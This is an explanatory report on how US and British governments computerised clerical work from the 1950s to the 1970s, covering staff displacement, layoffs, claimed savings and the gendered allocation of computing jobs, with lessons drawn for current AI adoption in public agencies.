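# What earlier public sector computerisation reveals about AI workforce transitions

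## What changed in government offices and how job effects are counted

Public sector computerisation is the use of machines to do the clerical work of government, such as keeping tax records, working out pensions and issuing payments. It began before computers existed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Impact of Automation*, a 1960 collection of articles, Herman Hollerith of the US Census Bureau pioneered mechanical data processing as early as 1889, and the Census Bureau brought in a large electronic computer for business purposes in 1951. Mainframes, large central computers shared by a whole agency, spread through government in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Terminals, word processors and personal computers reached clerks' desks in the 1970s and 1980s. Since 2023 agencies have been bringing in AI models that can do many kinds of office work. Each change raised the question of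 what would happen to the clerks, and for the older changes enough time has passed to see the outcome. Most of the cases come from the United States and Britain, with a few from Canada and Australia.

From the 1950s to the 1980s, US officials used the term automatic data processing (ADP) for work done with punched cards or computers, while electronic data processing (EDP) covered only the computers. Office automation meant word processors, terminals, personal computers and networks that clerks and officials used themselves. About 45 million Americans worked in offices when Congress's Office of Technology Assessment studied it in *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985). General-purpose AI means models that can read, write, make decisions and use software across many kinds of office work, rather than being built for one procedure.

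### The work itself

Before computerisation, when a form arrived at a pensions office, a clerk checked it against the enclosed evidence and the existing record. The clerk then copied the new facts onto the person's ledger page or card (known as posting), calculated what the person was due, wrote to tell them, and filed the papers where the next clerk could find them. Most government paperwork, whether for taxes, licences or benefits, follows some variation of these steps.

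When the US Social Security programme started payroll reporting in January 1937, it had to assign numbers to 26 million workers, and its index of their names took up 24,000 square feet of floor, according to the Social Security Administration's *Research Note #6*. IBM developed a new card-handling machine, the 077 collator, for the job. The agency began computing benefits with an electronic calculator in 1950. Its first general-purpose computer arrived in August 1955, entered service the following March, and gradually took over most of the programme's accounting.

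| Step | Punched cards | Mainframe | Desk terminal or PC | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and read | Little: a clerk reads the form and punches a card | Little: clerks still key most of the data | The clerk types straight into the record | Reads forms, letters and scanned evidence |
| Check | Matches one card against another | Tests every record against fixed rules | Flags errors as the clerk types | Compares the evidence with the claim and drafts a query |
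| Post | Prints the entry on a ledger sheet | Updates a master file on tape | Updates the file from the desk | Makes the entry in the agency's software |
| Calculate | Adds and totals | Works through the whole formula | Gives the answer on demand | Runs the calculation in other software and explains it |
| Write | Prints names and amounts | Prints cheques and standard letters | Speeds up typing and correcting | Drafts a reply to the particular letter |
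| File | Sorts cards | Replaces ledgers with tape | Finds the record on screen | Sorts, summarises and retrieves documents |

Punched cards and mainframes were most useful for the middle steps of this sequence, posting and calculating, because these follow fixed rules and a machine could repeat them millions of times. People still did the steps at either end, turning handwritten forms into data the machine would accept and dealing with claimants whose letters fitted no category. Mainframes even created a new clerical job, keying data all day. Terminals reduced the keying because one person could both take a claim and enter it, but that person still had to understand what the claimant meant. General-purpose AI is the first equipment that can also do a good part of the reading and replying. Whether an agency should let it settle claims is a separate question, and offices do not necessarily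 hand over a step as soon as a machine can do it.

### Why an office of government is not a firm

A pensions office cannot judge a computer purchase by comparing spending with earnings, as an insurance company can, because nobody pays a price for its decisions. Government agencies are therefore usually measured by output per employee, which is the volume of work completed, such as claims or tax returns processed, divided by the number of staff. This figure can double while the cost of each claim falls much less, because the agency now also pays to rent machines. It also does not show whether claims were decided correctly. That is part of the service outcome, meaning what the public receives, which includes accuracy, speed, access to a person, and payments wrongly made or stopped.

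The lack of a market price for government services also affects jobs. A firm that becomes cheaper to run can lower its prices, sell more and keep its staff busy, but an agency's workload depends mainly on the law and the size of the population. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the effect of office automation on employment to depend on whether productivity or demand for information rose faster, and in government legislators largely decide that demand. When the US Congress created Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, in 1965, the Social Security Administration had to hire and train 9,000 people, regardless of its use of computers. Growth in a programme can hide a great deal of displacement that would be visible if the programme were static.

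Government agencies are also funded differently from private firms. Legislatures vote budgets a year at a time, while a large computer system takes several years to build. If an agency justifies a system by the posts it will eliminate, its next budget may be cut by the expected saving before the system works. Agencies also have to serve everyone. A bank can turn away customers whose affairs are too much trouble, but a benefits office must deal with people who have no birth certificate or have used two surnames, and such cases take up a disproportionately large share of staff time.

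Government staff have protections that most private employees lack, chiefly tenure and formal rules on who is laid off first, but their unions often have less bargaining power. At congressional hearings in 1959 and 1960, James Langan of the AFL-CIO's Government Employes Council, a union body, said that government workers did not have the bargaining facilities of workers in private industry.

US federal law later set out what the unions could negotiate. Section 7106 of the federal labour statute, reproduced in *The Statute* by the Federal Labor Relations Authority (FLRA), which oversees federal labour relations, leaves the agency's budget, number of employees and layoffs to management. Technology, and the numbers and grades of staff in a unit, are negotiable only if the agency agrees to discuss them. A US personnel office guide, the *Labor-Management Relations Glossary*, counts computer terminals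 as technology, along with telephones, calculators and textbooks. Even when management alone makes the decision, unions can require the agency to negotiate the procedures it will follow and "appropriate arrangements" for employees whom the decision harms. In this process, called impact bargaining, a union can press for notice, retraining and first claim on vacancies. British unions sought broader "new technology agreements", which were collective agreements on the terms for introducing new equipment, such as consultation, job security, health and training.

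Even the narrower American right now covers far fewer people. President Trump's orders of March and August 2025 directed most agencies to cancel their union contracts on national security grounds. The share of federal staff in a bargaining unit fell from about 56 per cent early in 2025 to 38 per cent that December, according to Federal News Network's *OPM directs agencies to move forward with ending collective bargaining* (2026). In November 2026 an injunction restoring bargaining rights at the Department of Veterans Affairs was still on hold during an appeal, according to Wagner's *Judge* (2026). The federal prison service was also appealing against rulings that had stopped it from ending its union contracts, according to Wagner's *Bureau of Prisons appeals rulings blocking termination of union contracts* (2026).

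### How a post disappears

A post is a funded job in an agency's staffing plan, as distinct from the person who holds it. Most counts of computerisation's effect on jobs depend on this distinction, because an agency can abolish a post without dismissing anyone.

The gentlest way to reduce staff is attrition, in which the employer leaves posts empty when people resign, retire or die. Redeployment means moving staff whose work is disappearing into other posts with the same employer, usually with retraining. Downgrading means moving a worker to a lower-grade post, with or without pay protection. Workers can also be downgraded without changing posts. If software takes over the harder part of a job, the agency may decide that what remains deserves a lower grade. Under US federal rules, this kind of regrading, for "erosion of duties", does not count as a layoff action.

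The formal layoff procedure in the US federal government is the reduction in force, or RIF. *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, sets out the current rules, which took effect on 2 September 2026. An agency must follow them when lack of work, shortage of money, a cap on staff numbers or a reorganisation leads it to separate or demote people, furlough them for more than 30 days, or reassign them to posts that others hold. Employees generally get at least 60 days' notice. Not everyone affected is dismissed. Some move to an equivalent post, and others go down a grade, sometimes keeping their old grade or pay. Someone who loses a post may also have a right to take one held by a lower-ranked colleague, normally up to three grades down, so abolishing one post can affect several people.

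The ranking then decides who keeps their job. Federal rules used to put tenure and length of service ahead of performance ratings, according to *OPM Finalizes Rules Broadening Reduction in Force Authority* from NADO, an association of regional development organisations. Now ratings come first, with extra points for veterans, and tenure and length of service only break ties. Points are added up over three ratings, with 7 for "Outstanding" and 3 for "Fully Successful", and if someone has only one rating, it is multiplied by three. A recent recruit who is past probation and has a single "Outstanding" rating therefore scores 21, while a non-veteran with thirty years' service and three "Fully Successful" ratings scores 9. Long service protected staff in earlier rounds of computerisation, but it now gives federal staff very little protection.

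A layoff figure may capture little of this, as an invented example shows. A records unit has 100 posts, all filled. A new system, phased in over three years, will let 70 people do the work. Eight people leave each year for ordinary reasons, and the agency replaces none of them, which removes 24 posts. Of the six people still surplus, four retrain and move to an enquiry office elsewhere in the agency, and two accept lower-grade jobs in another unit. The records unit has lost 30 posts, but the agency has dismissed nobody.

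Had the old system stayed, the unit would have hired 24 people over those three years. Nobody can name them, so nobody complains on their behalf. Six employees have new jobs they did not ask for, two of them at a lower grade. Suppose the agency also regrades ten of the remaining 70 because software now does their calculations. Counting the 24 people never hired, 40 are then worse off or have had to move, though the layoff count is zero. Some of the 24 employees who left may have gone because the work had become dull or was moving to another city, but they appear in the figures as ordinary resignations. If the same cut had come in a single year, normal departures would have covered only about a quarter of it. Real cases can look much like this one. When the Treasury and the General Accounting Office computerised the handling of government cheques, they had laid off just two of 755 affected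 staff by June 1959. Avoiding layoffs is a real achievement for the people who kept their pay, but a layoff count does not measure how much work is available or how good it is.

### What to ask of each period

Four things are worth finding out about every round of computerisation. The first is who bargained, if anyone did, and what the law let them bargain about. The second is what happened to the staff, which requires tracking people as well as posts and counting those the agency would otherwise have hired. The third is how much the agency promised to save, how much it measured, and whether it subtracted the cost of machines and programmers from the clerical salaries it saved. The fourth is whether the service got worse, since an agency can cut staff by letting the queue grow.

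The evidence is patchy. Only a few conversions to computers are well documented, and for most of them the agency that ran the conversion also supplied the figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics drew its account of the early federal computers from congressional hearings, where officials described their own programmes, though several unions also testified. According to a footnote in that account, the hearings produced no data on the age, sex or education of the affected staff, on how far they moved up or down in grade, or on their later assignments. An agency whose conversion went badly had less reason to write it up. No one can observe the same office without the computer, so when employment rose after a machine arrived, the cause may have been a new law or a growing population. The older machines also did one procedure at a time, in offices that often had other clerical work to offer. An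 AI system that can do many of those other jobs as well may leave displaced staff with fewer jobs to move into.

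## The first US federal mainframes, 1956 to 1967

The US government had 524 computers in June 1960 and about 1,006 in June 1962, according to the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service's *Use of Electronic Data Processing Equipment* (1962). It records three days of hearings in October 1962, when a House subcommittee asked civilian agencies how they had planned for computers, what they had saved and what had happened to their clerks. Most of the witnesses were officials describing their own programmes. The subcommittee left out the Department of Defense, the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA because they had so many computers that it wanted to hold separate hearings. Defense employed about three-quarters of the government's computer staff in 1961, so the hearings cover the smaller part of federal computing. They do include the agencies that processed tax returns, veterans' benefits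 and government cheques, and these agencies employed thousands of clerks.

Nobody had a government-wide count of the jobs lost. The Civil Service Commission, then the government's personnel agency, asked a group of agencies how much automatic data processing (ADP) had changed their staff numbers in the year to June 1962. The agencies reported some increases and some decreases, but could not separate the effect of the computers from changes in their own duties. The Treasury came closest to an answer, with figures for the whole department over six years.

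### Where the Treasury's clerks went

Between July 1956 and June 1962, the Treasury brought computers into operations that employed 3,000 to 3,500 people, less than 5 per cent of its civilian staff. Carl Clewlow, the official who presented the figures, reported that about 30 per cent of these people moved into the new computer operation and about 46 per cent moved to other jobs. About 10 per cent lost their jobs, and the remaining 14 per cent left through attrition. The Treasury also hired 1,200 other people for computer work. At the end of the six years it needed about 1,000 fewer posts.

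Clewlow did not show how these figures fit together, but they do if nearly all the old posts disappeared.

| | If 3,000 people were affected | If 3,500 people were affected |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to the computer operation (30%) | 900 | 1,050 |
| Moved to other jobs (46%) | 1,380 | 1,610 |
| Lost their jobs (10%) | 300 | 350 |
| Left through attrition (14%) | 420 | 490 |
| Newly hired for computer work | 1,200 | 1,200 |
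| Computer posts in all (900 or 1,050, plus 1,200) | 2,100 | 2,250 |
| Net posts lost (people affected, less computer posts) | 900 | 1,250 |

The Treasury's own figure of about 1,000 falls within the range in the last row. The new operation therefore needed roughly two posts for every three the department removed, so counting only the removed clerical posts would make the saving look about three times as large as it was.

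The largest group moved to other jobs. They filled 1,400 to 1,600 vacancies that would otherwise have gone to other people, so those other people bore most of the loss of work. With over 84,000 civilian employees, the department was large enough to have that many openings in six years.

Between 300 and 350 people lost their jobs while the Treasury was hiring 1,200. Most of the new hires were probably keypunch operators, because the department filled nearly 90 per cent of its other computer jobs from its own staff. Some of the dismissed clerks may also have lived far from the new machines. A layoff rate of one in ten is much higher than the two in 755 that officials reported in 1959 for the computerised handling of government cheques, though that was a single, early conversion.

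Some of the disruption came from other agencies' computers. In 1958 the Veterans' Administration (VA), which paid pensions and ran life insurance for former members of the armed forces, decided to centralise its benefit accounts in Chicago. The Treasury wrote the VA's cheques, so it had to centralise the work of issuing about 60 million a year there too. As this and similar work moved, the Treasury closed seven regional offices, affecting more than 400 employees. By October 1962 it had avoided dismissing any of them by freezing hiring, using temporary staff and searching nationwide for vacancies, though these could be in another city.

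### How agencies kept layoffs down

The Civil Service Commission gave the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service a list of methods agencies were using to soften the effect on their staff. Several of these kept posts open for displaced clerks. Agencies stopped permanent hiring well before a changeover and let attrition reduce staff numbers. They covered the extra work of the changeover by making temporary appointments or borrowing staff from other units, which federal managers called a detail, so nobody new gained a claim to a permanent post.

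Agencies also tried to prepare clerks to move to other jobs. They told clerks early how the plan would affect them, with up to six months' notice. They trained clerks for other work, paid for them to relocate, and circulated their qualifications to other employers.

The other items on the list were exceptions to the government's own rules. Managers could waive the formal qualifications for a job, extend temporary appointments and details (temporary assignments to other jobs) beyond a year, and promote people temporarily. Eligible employees whose jobs were being eliminated could retire early on a pension. The Commission thought agencies had made the change in an orderly way, though it did not claim their record was perfect. It attributed much of this to most conversions taking several years.

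Agencies protected permanent staff from layoffs partly by hiring temporary workers. During a changeover, an office often had to run the old and new systems side by side, which took more people than either system alone. If the agency had hired permanent staff for this peak, it would have had to lay some of them off afterwards. The temporary workers' jobs ended with the work, and they do not appear in any layoff count. In 1962 the Treasury had between 1,000 and 2,000 temporary keypunch operators, compared with about 3,000 permanent staff in all its data processing.

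### The tax agency's plan

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax agency, used nearly all of these methods together, in a conversion larger than everything the Treasury had done in the previous six years. Its 62 district offices processed returns and kept taxpayers' accounts. Under a plan approved in March 1959, the IRS would put every account on a single master file of magnetic tape at Martinsburg, West Virginia. Nine regional service centres would prepare the data for Martinsburg and handle its output. With all of a person's taxes in one place, the IRS could work out a single net bill or refund and check compliance more easily.

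The IRS first estimated that about half of the districts' returns processing and accounting would move, removing about 6,000 of some 12,000 permanent district posts in those activities. The nine centres would have about 8,000 permanent staff, but the difference was not a net gain of 2,000 jobs from the plan, because the IRS was also phasing out the machines in three older service centres and its workload was growing. The difficulty for staff was location, since work from 62 districts was moving to nine centres. The IRS had decided to avoid layoffs if it possibly could, and to avoid forcing anyone to move to another commuting area. A clerk who lived too far from a centre to commute therefore needed a vacancy close to home.

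The IRS then spread the losses out by converting one region at a time. It began with Atlanta in January 1961, followed with Philadelphia two years later, and expected to finish by 1967. Each region's work moved over three years, about 10 per cent in the first, 15 per cent in the second and 25 per cent in the third. The agency set a minimum staffing goal for each of those years.

In an office with 100 affected posts, the schedule removed 10 in the first year, 15 in the second and 25 in the third. The last cut was by far the hardest, as it removed a third of the 75 posts that were left. If 8 per cent of staff left each year for ordinary reasons, departures would cover eight of the 10 posts cut in the first year but only six of the 25 cut in the third. This helps to explain why the IRS told its managers to move people before their work disappeared, while there was still time to wait for a suitable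 vacancy.

Managers filled posts in affected units temporarily to keep vacancies available, and reviewed openings across the agency for possible placements. They kept an inventory of affected employees' skills and gave these employees priority for jobs in the service centres. The Civil Service Commission agreed to waive qualification standards for capable people who could do a job after special training. It also let the IRS bring back former employees on temporary appointments and lend staff to other units for longer than the usual six months.

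The agency trained displaced staff in three phases. The first, before an employee had a firm offer, broadened the range of jobs they could do. The second, after the move, taught the new job. The third was for people who were finding it extremely difficult to get a new assignment. The agency also made a film called *ADP and You*, published a monthly newsletter with job openings, and planned to interview every employee directly affected. It met the leaders of employee groups to "spell out the latest developments" rather than to negotiate terms. Three decades later it was moving staff under a formal Redeployment Understanding, the subject of GAO's *Tax Administration* (1997).

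Revenue officials met in Atlanta to discuss the staffing plan a month after the agency invited bids for the computers, and about five months before it chose a supplier. According to the agency, its wish to avoid layoffs played an important part in the decision to phase the conversion over several years.

The first results were good. The Atlanta region's districts had to cut 530 permanent posts, and by June 1962, a year and a half after the service centre opened, they had cut about 260. The region had placed 206 employees in the centre or in continuing jobs elsewhere in the IRS, and the people in the other 54 or so posts had presumably resigned or retired. The agency reported no forced transfers and no "adverse personnel actions". The region was ahead of the national timetable, which called for cutting only about a third of the posts by the middle of the second year. But it still had half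 the cuts to make, and fewer employees remained who might leave voluntarily.

*Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963), a Labor Department study of the Atlanta region, covers what it describes as the first stages of the changeover. It came out in July 1963, only months after the second region was due to start. The IRS annual report for that year described the Atlanta centre as fully operative, while the Martinsburg computer centre was still building up. The Atlanta figures therefore come from partway through the changeover, in the region where the agency had made its first and most closely watched attempt. The findings may not be typical of other agencies either, because the Labor Department had chosen the IRS partly for its intensive staff planning. Studies of ordinary government conversions were scarce. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Implications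 of Automation and Other Technological Developments* (1963), a bibliography of 307 works, the section on technological change in government fills less than a page.

### The dispute over Philadelphia

The VA's experience shows how much the effect on staff depended on whether the surplus posts were spread out or in one building. When it computerised pensions and disability payments, it moved the work out of 66 offices. Between January 1960 and June 1962 it cut 614 posts there, about nine per office, and added about 150 at its new data processing centre outside Chicago. It laid off three people, all of whom had turned down jobs elsewhere. Officials partly credited delays in the conversion, which ran well past its target date and gave people more time to leave or move.

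The VA's life insurance work was concentrated in three centres, in Philadelphia, Denver and St Paul. Philadelphia was the largest and the first to convert. The VA installed a large computer there in July 1959 and had transferred about 3.7 million accounts to it by September 1960. The centre had 2,615 staff at the end of 1959 and 1,906 on 1 May 1962.

The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union that represented some of the staff, disagreed with the VA about what had happened to them.

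| | The union's account | The VA's account |
|---|---|---|
| Posts lost | 620 in two and a half years | 816 in three years, 398 of them because of automation |
| Downgrading | 175 people moved to a lower grade | 10 people refused a lower-grade post and lost their jobs |
| The 1962 layoff | 120 people at first, later 98, of whom 83 found jobs in other agencies and 15 lost their jobs | 69 people laid off on 30 April, including the 10 above |
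| Cause | The introduction of computers | Reorganisation and a shrinking workload |

Oddly, the VA gave higher figures than the union for both posts lost and people laid off. The union's 15 were people left without work, while the VA's 69 may include some who were formally laid off and then took jobs at other agencies. Even so, the two accounts cannot be fully reconciled. John McCart, who spoke for the AFGE, focused on downgradings rather than the number of layoffs. He argued that 175 downgradings were a serious disruption in themselves, and that many of the 83 people placed in other agencies had also gone down a grade.

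The VA had evidence that it had treated staff well. Its head of personnel read out a letter dated 5 March 1962 in which the union's Philadelphia lodge thanked the manager for how he had handled the layoff. The lodge praised the meetings with staff, the 90 days' notice and the steps to protect salaries. McCart replied that there had been further developments since March, and that efforts to place the remaining staff had sped up after the union appealed to the VA and the White House.

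The VA was less convincing about the cause of the April layoff. It argued that the layoff resulted from reorganisation and a decline in continuing work, not directly from the computer. But the number of policies across the three centres fell by only about 6 per cent between 1959 and 1962, while staff numbers at Philadelphia fell by 27 per cent between the end of 1959 and May 1962. Some of the remaining staff reduction came from the end of temporary projects and from better procedures, as the VA said. But the computer had already changed the office that the VA reorganised, and it is hard to see how anyone could cleanly separate the effects of the computer from those of the reorganisation.

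McCart's most important point to the subcommittee was that nobody lost a job when the VA first brought in computers, and that the harm appeared only some years later. At Philadelphia nearly three years passed between the computer's arrival and the layoff. This delay fits the method of conversion. While the centre was running two systems, it hired temporary staff to handle the extra work. Permanent staff became surplus only once the new system worked reliably, the backlog had gone and the temporary staff had left. A survey in the first year or two would have found the office as busy as ever, and its readers might have concluded that the computer was harmless.

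The VA reported that the computer had removed mainly routine work. Posts in the centre's four lowest grades fell from 1,873 to 929, while posts in grade 5 and above rose from 742 to 977. The average grade rose from about 4.2 to 4.6. But losing low-grade posts can raise the average even while some people move to lower grades. A clerk who lost a grade 6 post and accepted a grade 5 one was still worse off. The VA's witness said that the people it kept had more interesting work, but a woman in another agency told McCart that her old manual job had challenged her almost daily and that the automated work no longer did.

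The effects, which McCart compared to a "pebble in the pond", could also reach people who had never worked on the computerised task. The Brooklyn Army Terminal, a supply and transport base in New York, had recently installed a large computer and then learned that it would have to cut 128 jobs that year. When McCart asked his informant whether the computer had taken over those jobs, the man could not say. He expected the losses to fall across the whole base, on manual workers as well as clerks.

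The AFGE did not oppose the computers, but it wanted the Civil Service Commission to set up a placement unit that could require agencies to report their vacancies and expected surpluses in advance. The unit could also freeze hiring across a whole area until displaced staff had jobs. One agency was often recruiting for an occupation while another in the same city was laying off people who did that work. The union put the average cost of replacing a federal employee at $800, so it argued that the freeze would also save money. The subcommittee had recommended a hiring freeze two years earlier, and some agencies had applied one internally, but McCart was still asking for one that crossed agency lines.

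### What the computers saved

The agencies had justified their computers mainly by expected savings, or by work they could not do before. The Geological Survey, which maps the country and studies its minerals and water, rented a medium-sized computer in December 1956. The machine raised the Survey's yearly costs by about $156,700, according to *Review of Automatic Data-Processing Installation* (1959), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

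GAO judged that the Survey had planned adequately. A committee of Survey staff met 34 times between November 1954 and February 1956 to study the need for a computer. It forecast a net cost increase of $41,200 a year, with equipment rental rising by $58,600 and salaries falling by $17,400. In practice, rental rose by about $121,300 and salaries rose by about $35,500. Part of the gap arose because GAO counted a wider group of staff than the committee had. The number of affected staff fell only from 56 to 53. The payroll unit shrank from 19 people to 12, but the computing branch grew from 37 to 41 and employed more senior people.

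In return, the Survey could do scientific work that had been impracticable by hand, such as working out the arrangement of atoms in crystals and compiling records of river flow for flood control and bridge building. Science took up about three-quarters of the computer's time. By October 1958 the Survey had more work than the machine could handle, and it ordered a larger one that would add $127,500 to annual costs. The computer may well have been worth the money, though GAO did not judge how much the scientific results were needed. But it was new capacity, and savings on clerical salaries could not cover its cost.

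The VA's insurance work is a harder test because the agency did expect computers to save money there. It compared its yearly costs with an estimate of what they would have been without computers. With computers, the work cost about $600,000 more in fiscal year 1959, $2.1 million more in 1960 and $1.4 million more in 1961. The VA first saved money in 1962, when it gained $85,000. By then it was $4.1 million behind overall, and it expected to be $5.9 million behind a year later, after buying computers it had been renting. It forecast that it would recover these losses by about 1965 and be $18.9 million ahead by 1970.

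Nearly all of that saving was still to come when the VA's officials gave evidence. It depended on Denver, which had started converting only the month before, and St Paul, which was due to start the month after. The VA had already had to drop its first plan for those centres, which was to send their data to Philadelphia on punched cards over telephone lines and return urgent items by air freight, because the service would not have met its current standards. Philadelphia's own customers had already had similar trouble. The conversion interrupted service to policyholders for five days or more and left backlogs that the centre did not clear until late 1961. For more than a year, the VA paid more for a slower service, until the centre was again handling urgent cases as fast as it had before the computer.

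The computer raised output per employee. At Philadelphia, each member of staff looked after an average of 1,822 policies in 1958 and 2,184 in 1962, an increase of 362. The increases at Denver and St Paul, which did not have the new system, were 94 and 81. If Philadelphia would have improved by about as much without a computer, the machine accounts for roughly 270 to 280 of its extra policies per person, a gain of about 15 per cent. This figure does not allow for how much work each policy needed.

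Agencies rarely compared their forecasts with the results. The VA did so for a smaller computer installed at its Washington headquarters in October 1958. It had expected the machine to pay for itself in 18 months, but this took 37. The saving on operators' salaries was larger than forecast, at about $76,700 a year instead of $46,800, so the extra time must have come mostly from the cost of preparing for the machine and running it. The VA cautioned that the comparison was rough, because its workload had grown by 23 per cent and it had changed some of its other equipment.

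Edward Mahoney, the GAO official who opened the 1962 hearings, had seen similar problems in other agencies. Some agencies waited several months after a computer arrived before getting useful work from it. Some kept changing machines and had to rewrite their programs each time. Others transferred old reports to the new system without asking whether anyone still needed them, or rented more equipment than they could use. GAO found that success depended directly on how much planning an agency had done before acquiring the equipment.

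By 1962 some of the savings that agencies reported had little to do with clerks. The Treasury's savings bond office in Parkersburg, West Virginia, expected to save $450,000 a year in rental by replacing a computer it had installed in 1958. The department also expected to save more than $2 million a year by buying computers it had been renting, once the purchases had paid for themselves. Both decisions were sensible, but they reduced computer costs that the department did not have before it installed its first computers.

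A grade 4 clerk at the Geological Survey earned about $4,040 a year at 1959 rates, so 1,000 fewer posts at that level across the Treasury would have saved roughly $4 million a year. The Treasury expected its computers and other data processing to cost over $30 million in fiscal year 1963, with nearly 4,000 people running them. That total includes punched-card work that the department had been doing for years. Clewlow's statement includes no department-wide figure for the cost of the old methods, so the saving from six years of conversion remains unknown.

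## Who got the new computer jobs, 1950s to 1970s

For the US Treasury's clerks, the benefit of moving into the new computer operation depended on the job. Computer work ranged from typing numbers onto cards all day to redesigning a whole department's procedures. The US and British governments both had to decide who would do which jobs and at what pay.

### The jobs and their grades

Systems analysts studied how an office handled its cases and worked out how a computer could do the same. Programmers turned the analysts' designs into instructions for the machine. Operators ran the computer and related equipment, such as tape drives, card readers and printers. Keypunch operators typed the contents of paper forms onto cards that the machine could read.

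The Civil Service Commission gave the House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service a count of federal staff in all of these jobs except keypunching. The total nearly tripled in three years.

| Job | Staff in 1958 | Staff in 1961 | Median grade in 1961 | Starting pay at that grade, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems analyst | 0 | 1,663 | 12 | $9,475 |
| Systems administrator | 326 | 629 | 12 | $9,475 |
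| Programmer | 1,702 | 3,282 | 9 | $6,675 |
| Computer operator | 725 | 2,045 | 7 | $5,540 |
| Peripheral equipment operator | 226 | 636 | 4 | $4,110 |
| Total | 2,979 | 8,255 | | |

The pay rates come from *Women in the Federal Service 1939-1959* (Wells, 1962), a study for the US Women's Bureau. An analyst started on more than twice a peripheral operator's pay. Yet in 1962 the Commission still had no grading standard written for analysts' jobs, so agencies presumably had considerable freedom in choosing who got some of the best-paid new work.

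Keypunching employed more people than all the other jobs together. In 1959 the federal service had 9,191 women card punch operators, up from 6,321 five years earlier, and 4,392 people in the occupations that the Commission counted. Over the same five years the number of federal women in clerical work fell by about 15,000, with large losses among typists and filing clerks. Computers did not create all of the punching jobs, because some operators fed older punched-card machines. Women punch operators were poorly paid, earning an average of $3,821 in 1959, slightly more than clerk-typists and less than filing clerks. Employers regarded punching as clerical or secretarial and therefore as "women's work", according to the Computer History Museum's *Data entry*.

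Federal law had set pay by grade rather than by sex since 1923, so a woman programmer earned the same as a man in her grade. The pay gap arose because men and women got different jobs. Until 1962, agencies could specify a man or a woman when they asked the Commission for candidates. In 1959, 79 per cent of women in graded white-collar posts were in grades 1 to 5, while 65 per cent of the graded computer staff in the Commission's 1961 count were in grade 9 or above. Wells listed programming among the occupations in which women had made the most progress, but the Commission did not break its computer figures down by sex, so they do not show how many of the better jobs went to women.

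### Training from within

Agencies could rarely hire experienced programmers and analysts from outside, because federal pay was too low and such workers were scarce everywhere. They trained their own staff instead. The Commission surveyed a group of agencies that had filled 576 computer vacancies in fiscal year 1962. Their own employees took 82 per cent of these jobs, staff of other agencies took 8 per cent and outsiders took 10 per cent. Even among analysts, insiders filled 57 of the 81 vacancies.

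The Commission helped by letting agencies accept training in place of the experience a job formally required, and by allowing faster promotion for people who completed the training. Agencies filled programming vacancies at grades 4 to 14, so a clerk could in principle learn to program without first rising through the grades. It is unclear how many displaced clerks did so, because the survey did not record recruits' previous jobs, and an agency's "own employees" included senior accountants as well as filing clerks.

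After training people, agencies had to keep them. In the surveyed agencies, 6 programmers resigned in 1958 and 64 in 1962, and 35 of those 64 took jobs outside the federal government. One office lost 8 of its 69 computer staff to private employers in a year and described the 8 as very capable. Another lost two grade 12 employees to jobs paying $10,000 and $12,000. Even after Congress raised federal pay in October 1962, the top grade 12 salary was just under $12,000.

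These losses were small compared with the 712 computer staff the agencies trained in 1962, but the Commission thought the best people were leaving. It also doubted that agencies could fill computer posts internally indefinitely, because those that rated their candidates had judged nearly a third of them average or worse.

### Britain's machine grades

The British civil service put women into low-paid machine grades, then reserved the better computing posts for men it had to train from scratch. The historian Mar Hicks made this argument in a doctoral thesis, *Compiling Inequalities* (2009), and a book, *Programmed Inequality* (2017).

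In 1948 the government created a Machine Operator Class, with three grades, for people who ran calculating, accounting and punched-card machines. It intended the class for large sections of machine staff, but departments soon applied it wherever women did machine work. They gave the jobs to women, mostly young and single. Government studies found the work about as intellectually demanding as ordinary clerical work, but it paid less and had a much shorter promotion ladder. According to Gilbey's (2017) review of *Programmed Inequality*, the senior machine grade paid women £385 to £460 a year in 1953 and men £460 to £570. Very few men did the job.

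In 1954 the government conceded equal pay for its own staff, but only in grades that men and women shared. An official inquiry had estimated that 54 per cent of women in the civil service worked in grades confined to women, such as typists and machine operators. These became the "excluded grades", and their staff stayed on the women's rate. A Treasury memorandum of 1960 advised that any man who took such a post should be paid no more than a woman.

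Hicks found a case from 1959 in the records of the Combined Tabulating Installation, the government's central punched-card bureau in London, which was getting an electronic computer. A woman in the senior machine grade had been doing the programming, and her managers' minutes credited her with "a good brain and a special flair for this type of work". They nonetheless decided that programming should now belong to Executive Officers, who were on the middle-management ladder. The officer they chose to run the new section was, they wrote, "new and inexperienced". They planned for her to carry on programming and help train her replacement for about nine months, with a bonus instead of a promotion, and then become an assistant to the new programmer. Hicks (2017), in *A Feature, Not a Bug*, reports that they carried out this plan, that she trained two men with no computing experience, and that her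 supervisors discussed when she might leave to marry.

The bureau's formal report was less flattering about its operators, saying that none had the calibre for programming. It also rejected recruiting bright girls from grammar schools, on the ground that they would be unhappy with the dull work, such as punching, that new women, but not new men, had to do first.

By 1962 the policy was to draw most programmers from the Executive Class, which had about 70,000 members. Women made up about 20 per cent of that class in the early 1950s and 8 per cent on a later count. Managers wanted people who understood how departments worked, which was reasonable for designing a pensions system, but most of those who understood the machines were in a different class.

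The division of computing work between men and women varied by site. At Risley and Winfrith, two sites of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, women did all the commercial computing in 1966 and men did most or all of the scientific computing, on broadly similar machines. At Windscale and Capenhurst, women did the scientific computing too.

### The men left as well

Few members of the Executive Class wanted to program. They feared getting stuck in a "backwater", and government pay lagged behind industry's. When one call for trainees in the mid-1960s brought few applicants, the government reissued it with a paragraph explaining what a programmer did and a promise that anyone who failed could return to their old post.

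The shortage gave some women an opening. As late as 1967 the central bureau was sending women from the machine grades to learn programming. In 1969, when the bureau had 17 senior machine operators under 25, a manager complained that "these girls" could so quickly earn more than clerical officers, and proposed delaying promotions wherever he could. In 1970 the civil service set up a new automatic data processing grade for programmers and analysts, and did not let the Machine Operator Class nominate anyone for it.

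In 1970, close to 40 per cent of junior programmers and analysts resigned. Most of them were men, and many went to better-paid jobs in industry after the government had trained them. Marriage accounted for only about 5 per cent of programmers' resignations that year, although managers had often argued that training women was a waste because they left to marry.

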